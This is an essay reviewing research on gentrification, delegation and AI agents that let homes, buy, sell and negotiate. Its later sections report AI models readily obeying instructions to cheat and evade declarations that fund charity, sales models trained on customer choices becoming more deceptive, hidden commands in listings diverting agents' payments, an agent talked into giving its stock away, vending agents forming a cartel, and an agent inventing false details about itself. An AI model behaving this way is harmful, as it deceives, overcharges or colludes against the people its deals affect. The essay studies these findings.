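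The efficiency calculation counts a tenant's attachment to her home only up to what she can afford to pay. The tenant who would pay up to €1,200 may be willing to do so because her mother lives downstairs. The calculation leaves out what her staying is worth to other people. If she looks after a neighbour's children, her departure harms the neighbour directly, even though a higher rent caused her to leave.

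*Why is Gentrification a Problem?* describes critics' concern that the complex social networks poorer residents have built break down when some of them move away, while others stay and pay more to live somewhere that no longer feels like theirs. It also mentions the hope that gentrification will bring money and tax revenue back to districts that have lost businesses and jobs. The calculation has to include both good and bad direct effects.

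The main parts of gentrification divide up roughly like this:

| Effect | How it reaches people | Does an ideal competitive market take it into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, crowding, broken building rules | Directly | No |
| Friends and helpful neighbours leave | Directly, for those who stay | No |
| A useful shop closes | Directly, for its customers | No |
| Higher taxes pay for better services | Directly, as a benefit | No |
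| Tenants who stay pay more | Through prices | Yes, as an equal gain to landlords |
| A tenant leaves because of the rent | Through prices, for her | Yes, up to the amount she could pay to stay |

The closed shop belongs partly in both groups. The shopkeeper's higher rent is a gain to his landlord, but customers who relied on the shop have lost something that nobody else receives as income.

### How harmless deals add up

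The twenty households lose only €20 each, so an owner who thinks about one neighbour at a time may decide that the visitors do no serious harm. A second difficulty arises when each new let does more damage than the last.

Suppose the first home on a street let to visitors costs the neighbours €100 a month in total, the second adds €200, the third €300, and so on. Each owner earns €300 a month more than she would by letting to a family. The first two lets bring their owners more than they cost the neighbours, and the third breaks even. If ten owners let to visitors, they gain €3,000 a month between them and the neighbours lose €5,500. Yet an owner who pictures the street as it was before any visitors came will think her let does €100 of harm for €300 of gain.

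The economist Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided cities, and simulations based on his work explore this kind of accumulation. In Houy (2021), *Forecasts in Schelling's segregation model*, 3,240 people live in 36 neighbourhoods, and each person's ideal neighbourhood is half full. They take turns considering a random empty home and move if they prefer it. At the start, most neighbourhoods are about 40% full and average satisfaction is about 0.8 out of 1. By the end, some neighbourhoods are empty, the others are 75% to 80% full, and average satisfaction has fallen to about 0.5. Each move looks like an improvement to the person making it, but it also changes the neighbourhoods for everyone else.

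Houy's model has no prices. *Socioeconomic agents as active matter in nonequilibrium Sakoda-Schelling models* (Zakine, Garnier-Brun and colleagues, 2024) adds a simple housing market to a similar model. Without prices, the model city can start with everybody at the ideal density and still end up with crowded clusters and empty areas. This happens because a few people move more or less at random, the places they leave become slightly too empty, and their former neighbours start to follow.

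Zakine and colleagues then make homes more expensive where more people live nearby. With the rule for moving that they use in their simulations, an evenly spread population starts to cluster when:

ρ(1 − ρ) × Γ × (u′ − γ) > 1

Here ρ is the share of homes that are occupied, and Γ measures how reliably people choose the better home. The benefit of a slightly fuller neighbourhood is u′, and the extra cost of living there is γ, both in units of satisfaction. In one simulated city, 30% of homes are occupied and Γ is 100, which makes u′ about 0.67. By the formula, clustering stops once γ is above about 0.62. Prices therefore have to cancel out nearly all the attraction of a fuller neighbourhood to stop clustering.

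In this model, higher prices reduce crowding, which critics of price-maximising agents would probably not expect. But Zakine and colleagues point out that spreading people out does not necessarily make them better off. They also note that in some other models, people are drawn to expensive areas because a high price signals status.

Prices have the opposite effect in Ortega, Rodríguez-Laguna and Korutcheva (2020), *Avalanches in an extended Schelling model*. A rise in land prices forces some poorer residents out, and the vacancies attract other groups. Some of the remaining residents do not tolerate their new neighbours and leave too, which can set off an avalanche of departures. The sizes of these avalanches follow a power law, so most are small and a few are very large. If real streets behaved like this, it would be hard to predict which let would lead to a large avalanche.

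Whether prices prevent the damage or start it therefore depends on what the modeller assumes, and we can't infer from either result what happens in a real city. Zakine and colleagues say that Schelling's model is not well suited to explaining urban segregation, which is closely tied to past and present public policy. In *The Effects of Inequality, Density, and Heterogeneous Residential Preferences on Urban Displacement*, Boeing (2017) simulates rising land values pushing out the first, poorer settlers, and calls the simulation a toy model. *Dynamic models of gentrification* (2024) simulates low-, medium- and high-income residents moving around a grid, but nobody in the model owns several properties. The paper suggests adding multiple-property owners to model concentrated wealth and short-term lets.

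The models also simulate people choosing where to live, whereas Edelman's agents choose who gets a home. The models show that a sequence of individually sensible decisions can leave everyone worse off. Finding out how often this happens, and whether software makes it more likely, requires data on actual lets, rents and moves.

### What a caring owner can fix

A value-aware agent is designed to act on its owner's values as well as on price. It reduces harm to the neighbours only as far as the owner cares about them, so it would still pick the visitors for the owner whose regard for residents is worth €200. Jehiel and colleagues note that their model could account for a seller's own loss from the sale by subtracting it from the price she receives. The neighbours' losses would influence her choice only if she felt them as her own or could charge for preventing them.

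She would also need to know what other owners were doing, because on the street where each let does more damage than the last, the tenth owner has to weigh €1,000 of harm, not €100. An agent that tracked other lets could help with this.

Foresight can sometimes partly substitute for altruism. When Houy's simulated residents predict how full each neighbourhood will become, their average satisfaction can reach 0.92, even though they care only about themselves. This works for a fairly narrow range of settings, and some others produce repeated swings between crowding and emptiness. The residents benefit from looking ahead because they will have to live with the crowding, whereas an owner who lives elsewhere has much less reason to care what her agent predicts.

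Rents are harder for her to influence. Even an owner who cares about every tenant in the city can do little alone, because one flat hardly affects the market. If she lets to the family, the family benefits, but tenants in the next street will pay almost the same rent as they would have otherwise.

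## Experiments on markets, delegation and concern for others

An owner's regard for residents may fall below €350 a month when she bargains with rival bidders, and fall further when software bargains for her. If so, even an agent that learned her values by watching her trade would learn a weakened version of them. Experimenters have tested both possibilities with real money, though mostly with small sums and in tasks unrelated to housing.

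### Mice for sale

The best-known evidence that trading weakens concern for others comes from *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013). Falk and Szech gave participants in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters kept alive any that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% took the money.

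Other participants traded in pairs, with a buyer and a seller who had a mouse bargaining over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market, with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 75.9%, and prices fell as trading went on. For goods that raised no moral question, trading instead of choosing alone made little difference.

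Falk and Szech suggest that traders feel less guilty because it takes two people to make a deal, and that seeing others trade makes trading look acceptable. They also think that bargaining draws attention to the money and away from the mouse. This last explanation is close to Edelman's worry about context, except that here people lose sight of the context without any software.

The study has attracted a lot of criticism. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2013) called the study's main claim unfounded and argued that its results support the opposite conclusion.

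Repetition is probably the most serious problem. People who decided alone decided once, but the traders bargained repeatedly, so a seller who held out in one round faced the same temptation in the next. When later experimenters repeated the individual decision as well, the difference between trading and deciding alone disappeared. Perhaps people give way when someone keeps offering them money. An owner whose agent forwards forty offers from party groups might give way for the same reason.

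The falling prices are weak evidence too. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at least two sellers must go without a deal, so those who are willing to sell undercut each other. The price can fall even if no one's views about the mice have changed, because sellers who refuse on principle don't affect it.

### Paying more to avoid harm

In the mouse market, traders could avoid the harm only by not trading. An owner with two bidders can also accept less money from the family. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied a choice more like hers. In their laboratory market, firms could make a product cheaply in a way that harmed a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm.

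In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price. This generally held when more sellers competed or consumers had less information. Participants in China also showed some concern for the third party, but substantially less. In both countries, people showed less concern in the market than when they made a comparable choice outside it, so trading seems to have weakened their concern.

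FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful replication, by Bartling and others (2019). They also tested whether people care less about harm when it is spread across many people, and found only a slight effect. This is mildly encouraging for the twenty households who would lose €20 each. It suggests that an owner who cares about €400 of harm to one neighbour would not ignore it just because twenty neighbours share it.

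### "If I don't, someone else will"

Hart and Zingales left open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people use the fact that others would do the harm as an excuse for doing it themselves.

An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so, but not when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The published version is more cautious, and reports only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the effect of the excuse that somebody else could do it.

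If this is right, the excuse should work well in letting homes. Most people think it is wrong to lie to a tenant, but few would say the same about accepting the higher of two lawful bids. An owner who expects the oligarch to rent next door if she refuses him can give that as her reason for taking his money. The reason may even be correct, which makes it hard to argue with. The excuse would be less persuasive in a town where people openly disapprove of letting homes to visitors.

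### Forty-five ways to run the experiment

The results above differ partly because the experimenters made different choices about what to sell, whom to harm and how often to repeat the decision. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to measure how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour and received 95 designs. They ran 45 of these, selected at random, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to them.

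On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. If moral behaviour followed a bell curve, the average person under competition would be at about the 47th percentile of people not competing. An effect of that size could matter across millions of deals but wouldn't be noticeable in any one owner.

The results also differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design. With roughly 400 people per design, the standard error is about 0.1, so the variation is about 0.16, nearly twice the average effect. Taken at face value, these figures imply that competition would *improve* behaviour in about three out of ten reasonable designs.

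This makes it hard to rely much on the mouse market or any other single experiment. It also leaves a gap, because competition is only one feature of a market. A large offer from a lone bidder may tempt an owner as much as a bidding war would.

### Hiring someone to be selfish

There is stronger evidence that people behave worse when someone else acts for them. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly shared money with a recipient. Some principals decided how much to give, while others hired agents to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

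*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports, in its review of this literature, that principals tended to choose the agents who gave least and used them to deflect responsibility. A principal could therefore leave a recipient with nothing without deciding to, just by picking an agent who did well for her. Owners do something similar when they choose letting agents, whether people or programs, by the rents they achieve.

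Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe work by Bartling and Fischbacher that complicates this. When recipients could punish unfair treatment, principals became keener to delegate, because the agent could take the punishment instead. But the agents chose fairer outcomes, and the overall rate of fairness was much the same as without delegation. It is not obvious how a tenant would punish software, since a bad review or a boycott would have to be aimed at the owner or the company that made the software.

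It also matters who chooses to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could keep the decision or pass it to an agent, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did. So people who choose to make their own decisions may not be the most generous.

### Turning a dial towards profit

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens with machines. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

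The first experiment had 597 participants in the United States. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
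| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to copy | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial had seven settings. When a participant turned it towards profit, the program set a higher target for the total and changed rolls at random until the total reached it. The participant never had to name a false number. Köbis and colleagues think so many people cheated because they could ask for more money without telling the machine to lie, which made it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

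In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the program. The results were very similar among those who used it. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated with each interface. So the dial doesn't seem to have made people more likely to delegate, but it did change what they asked for when they delegated.

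Only the setting for full accuracy counted as honest, so people choosing among the seven settings at random would have looked honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The pattern held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. But careless choices would raise the reported numbers too. The experiment is good evidence that the dial produced more cheating, but weaker evidence that 85% of people knowingly wanted it.

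The sums were also tiny. Nobody lost a home over 25 cents, and people might be more careful with larger stakes, or more tempted.

### What the machines did when asked to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then replaced the dial with ordinary written instructions, which are closer to how people use AI agents now. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between those for the human agent and those for the chatbot.

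The agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 40% of such requests, even though they earned more by complying. This supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point that a human agent brings her own standards to the job, so replacing her with software can remove a check that the principal didn't know existed.

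A second task involved harm to somebody else. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals asked machines for slightly more evasion than human agents, intending machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%. When principals asked for full evasion, machines declared nothing in 61% of cases and human agents in 26%.

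But the human agents were no more likely than the machines to be completely honest. When asked for full evasion, both groups declared the full income about 35% of the time. Among those who did cheat, most people cheated by less than their principal wanted, while the machines almost always evaded in full. A human letting agent might quietly favour a decent tenant at a slightly lower rent, and automation could easily remove this kind of partial obedience.

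Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness was less effective than a flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's own instructions. If the same holds for letting, "be considerate to the neighbours" would work less well than "no groups of more than six", but somebody has to foresee the problem to write the specific rule.

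These models are several generations old by late 2026, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of what current models would do. Trials in which AI agents trade with each other are a better guide. The dial results are less dated because they measured people's behaviour, using a few lines of code that followed instructions.

In a supplementary experiment that more closely resembles the market for agents, principals chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, as the principals in Hamman and colleagues' study had preferred stingy ones, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Good safeguards in one company's agent may not help much if owners can see that a rival's agent earns more.

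### When programming made people more cooperative

Other experiments found the reverse. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), participants decided whether a car should run its air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but was worse for the environment. Some chose as if they were driving, and others programmed an autonomous car in advance. Those who programmed the car were more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

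According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first experiment had 96 American participants, and larger follow-ups replicated the result. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports 1,225 volunteers in total. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the experimenters varied the task, for example by letting people revise their choices or telling them whether others were cooperating. In the first experiment, the effect appeared regardless of participants' social values, so it wasn't confined to people who were already public-spirited.

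The researchers hadn't expected this result. Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to think AI representatives might make people more selfish. Their explanation is that programming makes short-term rewards less noticeable. For example, someone programming a car a week in advance doesn't feel the heat that would make a driver turn on the air conditioning.

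De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had already reported in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (2018) that people made fairer offers in bargaining tasks when they acted through an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that people in this line of work behaved just as fairly when they only had to state in advance what they would do in each situation, with no mention of an agent. If so, the fairer behaviour came from planning ahead rather than from using an agent. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance than when they interacted directly.

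Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran an experiment using a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left, but if it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

Eight of the 12 groups who played for themselves reached the target. When players instead chose one of five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups did. When they set up an agent themselves, specifying how much it should give depending on what the others had given, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, the two kinds of delegation combined would outperform playing for oneself by at least this much about one time in six, even if delegation made no difference.

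A larger follow-up casts doubt on the benefit. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. When players could choose from five contributions in each round, 91% of groups who played for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of those who used agents.

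The people who delegated were not more selfish. Their agents contributed something in more of the rounds, and with three options to choose from, the delegating groups gave more in total. After a failure, people with agents raised their contributions in a second game, whereas groups without agents tended to give less. Nobody could adjust an agent during play, so some groups paid far more than necessary and others narrowly missed the target. An owner could have a similar problem if she gave her agent a sensible rule about visitors in January and the street had changed by June.

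### Setting a goal or specifying conduct

These results conflict largely because the principals had to specify different things. In the collective-risk game, a player who wanted to rely on the others' contributions had to tell her agent to contribute nothing, or knowingly pick an agent that would. Only 8.3% of those who set up their own agents made one that always gave nothing. In the car experiments, people had to decide what the car would do. With Köbis and colleagues' dial, participants chose an aim and left the machine to work out whom to deceive and how.

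Köbis and colleagues' work offers the cleanest comparison because the task and payments stayed the same and participants were randomly assigned to an interface. Having participants set a goal instead of a rule for each roll cut honesty from about 75% to about 15%. About a quarter of written instructions asked for dishonesty, close to the result with rules, presumably because it is awkward to write "lie for me".

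But people who wrote rules for the die were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. So having to spell out each case may limit the damage from delegation, but it can't be the whole reason that people cooperated *more* in the other experiments.

The incentives differed too. In the original collective-risk game, if all six players give half their money, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody gives anything, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 units on average. Even a selfish player would therefore want the group to succeed, and planning ahead may help her see that. Someone who reports a die roll honestly gets no such reward, and neither does an owner who turns down visitors for the sake of neighbours she never meets.

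The optimistic results may hold least well in bargaining. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three sets of researchers, led by Grosz, Elmalech and Manistersky, who asked people to design agents for negotiating or trading. Although the designers specified how their agents would behave, the agents were more selfish than people usually are when they deal with each other directly. De Melo and colleagues found that people bargained more fairly through agents, so this isn't settled. Still, it would be rash to assume that an owner who writes detailed instructions for letting her flat will write generous ones.

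Unlike someone who lies, an owner who tells her agent to get the highest rent has nothing to hide, so she has less need of an interface that lets her avoid facing what she is asking for. The effect of a profit goal might therefore be smaller for her than it was in the die experiment. But she also has no rule against lying to hold her back.

The theory of incomplete instructions assumes that an owner leaves out her concern for residents because she can't list everything she cares about. The dial experiment suggests that she may instead prefer not to be asked. A letting app could find out by asking her, before it takes any bids, how much rent she would give up to keep the flat for a local family. If she had merely forgotten to mention residents, she would enter a figure. An owner who preferred not to be asked might skip the question or enter zero, though entering zero would require her to make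 the choice herself.

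## Experiments with AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Language models have learned from human writing how deals usually go. If a landlord tells one to get the best price, it might haggle relentlessly, settle early to be agreeable, or ask who the tenant is. Köbis and colleagues found that models complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, but the models in their study reported numbers and didn't bargain. Other researchers have since let models trade with each other, sometimes using people's real belongings.

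### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, each as both buyer and seller. The researchers gave the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget, and told it to get the lowest price and reject anything over the budget. They gave the seller's agent the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost, and told it to make as much profit as possible without selling below that cost.

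Buying agents sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the other seven models stayed below 3%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer with $500 to spend on an iPhone whose agent agreed to pay $900. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some budgets were deliberately set below the seller's cost, so the agent should have refused the deal.

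The agents bargained less hard when they had generous budgets. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Some weaker models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller's agent how much they could spend.

The agents did not make these mistakes out of consideration for anyone. They knew the prices and the product's features, but even when the product was a house, they had no information about neighbours or who would live there. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would bring them closer to the pure price-maximiser of the theory.

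Researchers also often judge the agents by money alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining in supply chains, examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. It also notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with one by one, so a systematic error could spread across many contracts. The same risk would apply to a company using agents to let thousands of flats.

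A good price-maximiser may be pleasant to deal with. In February 2025, people around the world entered negotiating agents in an online contest, and MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper about the contest, suggests that models trained on human writing may respond to warmth much as people do. A tenant can therefore infer very little from an agent's friendly reply about whether it will consider anything except the rent.

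### Agents that knew what else their users wanted

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave agents something besides price to consider. In their simulated market, customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and placed orders. Each restaurant customer wanted particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's gain from an order was:

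utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a cheap meal in the wrong place was worth nothing.

The agents mostly took the amenities into account. Using ordinary keyword search, commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left customers better off than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the search gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. So a language model can consider more than price when its instructions include other requirements. But these requirements were explicit and concerned only the customer's own evening. The simulation did not include neighbours who might be affected by a restaurant's live music.

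Giving the agents more options made their choices worse. When they saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In 60% to 100% of cases, the agents also accepted the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues think this helps explain the poor choices from longer lists, though it does no harm when all the offers are equally good. They also expect accepting first offers to reward businesses for replying quickly instead of improving what they sell. A letting agent that chose tenants this way would pick the applicant whose software replied first, even if another applicant had bid more or would make a better neighbour.

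An agent can also fail because it knows too little about its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents tried to get them one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about people.

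This fits the theory of incomplete instructions, since the agents never learned much of what people wanted, even though finding out was part of their job. An owner's view on party groups is probably easier to discover than her taste in novels, if someone asks.

### A market in colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) has the best examples of agents trading for reasons other than money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on Slack without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

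Some participants asked for things that had little to do with money. One wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, and saw the market as a chance to help them with their hobbies. Another had her agent offer a free day with her dog, which a colleague's agent accepted. A third let Claude buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

In all these cases, a person had supplied the wish. The closest an agent came to considering something other than money unprompted was when the one selling the ping-pong balls welcomed the idea that they were going to "a fellow Claude". It was responding to who the buyer was, but there is no sign that it gave up any money for that reason. Other unprompted details were false. For example, one of the agents arranging the dog's day out said that it had just moved house and acquired an interesting chair.

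This was a friendly setting, since everyone worked together and the median item cost $12. Anthropic doesn't report whether the man who wanted to seem nice ended up with less money. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. An owner who prefers residents may therefore do better to specify a lower rent for them than to ask her agent to be kind.

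### Better agents get better prices

Anthropic also secretly compared two models. It repeated the market four times, and in two of the runs each participant had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, and $38 when Haiku was.

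The participants didn't seem to notice, and they rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them.

Zhu and colleagues measured the same problem by pairing weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The 14% is the fall in the price paid, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The seller's costs stayed the same, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. These figures come from only 39 negotiations, with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property.

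If the same gap applied to rents, a weak agent could cost an owner more than a competent agent that lacks context. The weak agent would lose her 14% of the visitors' €1,800, or €252 a month, about five times the €50 she loses when a competent agent ignores her regard for residents.

Some of the inequality comes from the people giving the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents won a larger share, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

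*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that the results AI agents negotiated depended on who had written their instructions, even though everyone had the same goal. Participants' individual characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results, although the agents did not have access to those characteristics. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and some effects of gender and personality were the reverse of those in human bargaining.

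So an owner's traits can influence her agent even if she doesn't mean them to. But we can't infer that her concern for the neighbours would influence it in the same way. Everyone in the experiment was paid to pursue money and had nobody else to worry about, so the differences probably reflect bargaining style and skill at writing instructions, which the paper calls "machine fluency".

The evidence conflicts on whether the model or the instructions matter more. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, but Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions in both the book swap and the staff market. This may be because the car negotiators wrote and tested detailed playbooks, while the instructions in the staff market came from a short interview with Claude, which may have reduced the differences between people.

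In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could also reduce inequality if everyone had a good one, for example by comparing prices and spotting deceptive practices. But a business that rents flats for visitors all year has more reason to pay for a good agent, and more practice at instructing it, than a family looking for one home. This advantage could decide who gets a flat when their bids are close.

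### Training on what sells

A company could train its model on whatever customers choose, as well as telling it to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models. Each model wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers who chose between pairs of pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch.

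The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products and looked for claims that misrepresented the original product descriptions. The gain in win rate below is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
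| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Misleading claims became more common in all four cases, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. But the effect is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024. With Qwen, deception rose by up to 57% with almost no gain in sales, so deception can't have been the main way of winning customers.

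The customers also saw only the pitches. They couldn't compare them with the product description, return the goods or leave a bad review, all of which might discourage lying in a real market. In 925 comparisons, however, real people preferred the second Llama version's pitch to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time.

If a company trained AI letting agents to maximise the number of leases signed, a similar process might teach them to describe a noisy street as quiet. This would harm the tenant, who is a party to the deal. El and Zou also simulated elections and social media, where disinformation increased in most cases, but they did not measure any resulting harm to the public.

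### Customers who talk the agent round

An agent that considers more than price has to decide which of a business's claims to believe. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. These barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the hidden commands often diverted all payments to the business that used them.

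People can also talk AI agents into giving goods away. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop, with tools for researching products and emailing wholesalers. Anthropic later had Claude run a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices. According to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, Claude started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists talked Claude into giving away all its stock, including the console and the fish.

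The newsroom shopkeeper clearly didn't act only to make money, but the people who benefited were those who were good at persuading it. This weakens the hope that agents will consider who the tenant is, because software could send Rutt's reassurances about his age and long marriage on behalf of ten fraternity boys.

Agents that run businesses may also work together against their customers. Andon Labs, which helped run the office shop, also makes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Futurism reported that AIs running vending machines formed a cartel after being told to maximise profits at all costs. Of the cases here, a cartel comes closest to harming outsiders, because customers had no part in the agreement. But customers can at least refuse to buy an overpriced drink, an option that doesn't protect neighbours who aren't buying anything.

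### The cost of sellers' attention

A buyer's agent can make copies of itself and negotiate with many sellers at once. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, work out how many copies it should launch and the highest price it should authorise them to pay. The buyer's expected payoff is:

Π = (V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δ(mq − S)

Here m is the number of negotiations, b is the highest price, and q is the chance that any one seller accepts it. The chance that at least one seller accepts is S = 1 − (1 − q)^m. The purchase is worth V to the buyer, and failing to make it costs L. Each negotiation costs κ, and each acceptance beyond the one the buyer needs costs δ.

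Xu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a buyer with more negotiators should offer less. For example, suppose a flat is worth €2,000 a month to a renter, and landlords' lowest acceptable rents are spread evenly between €1,000 and €2,000. Assume that she loses nothing by negotiating, cancelling or failing to get a flat. With one negotiator, her best offer is €1,500, which has a 50% chance of success. With ten, each approaching a different landlord, her best offer is about €1,213, and there is a 91% chance that at least one landlord accepts. On average, she also cancels on about 1.2 other landlords who accepted.

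In this example, the renter should contact as many landlords as possible, because she loses nothing when they spend time on her. The δ term can include harm to sellers, but only as much as the buyer chooses to count. The model has only one buyer, so it doesn't cover what would happen if many renters did this and together overused landlords' attention. A landlord with hundreds of enquiries might then sort them by bid alone, because bids are easiest to compare. If so, negotiation that takes renters little effort could make landlords behave more like price-maximisers, even if they would rather choose a tenant carefully.

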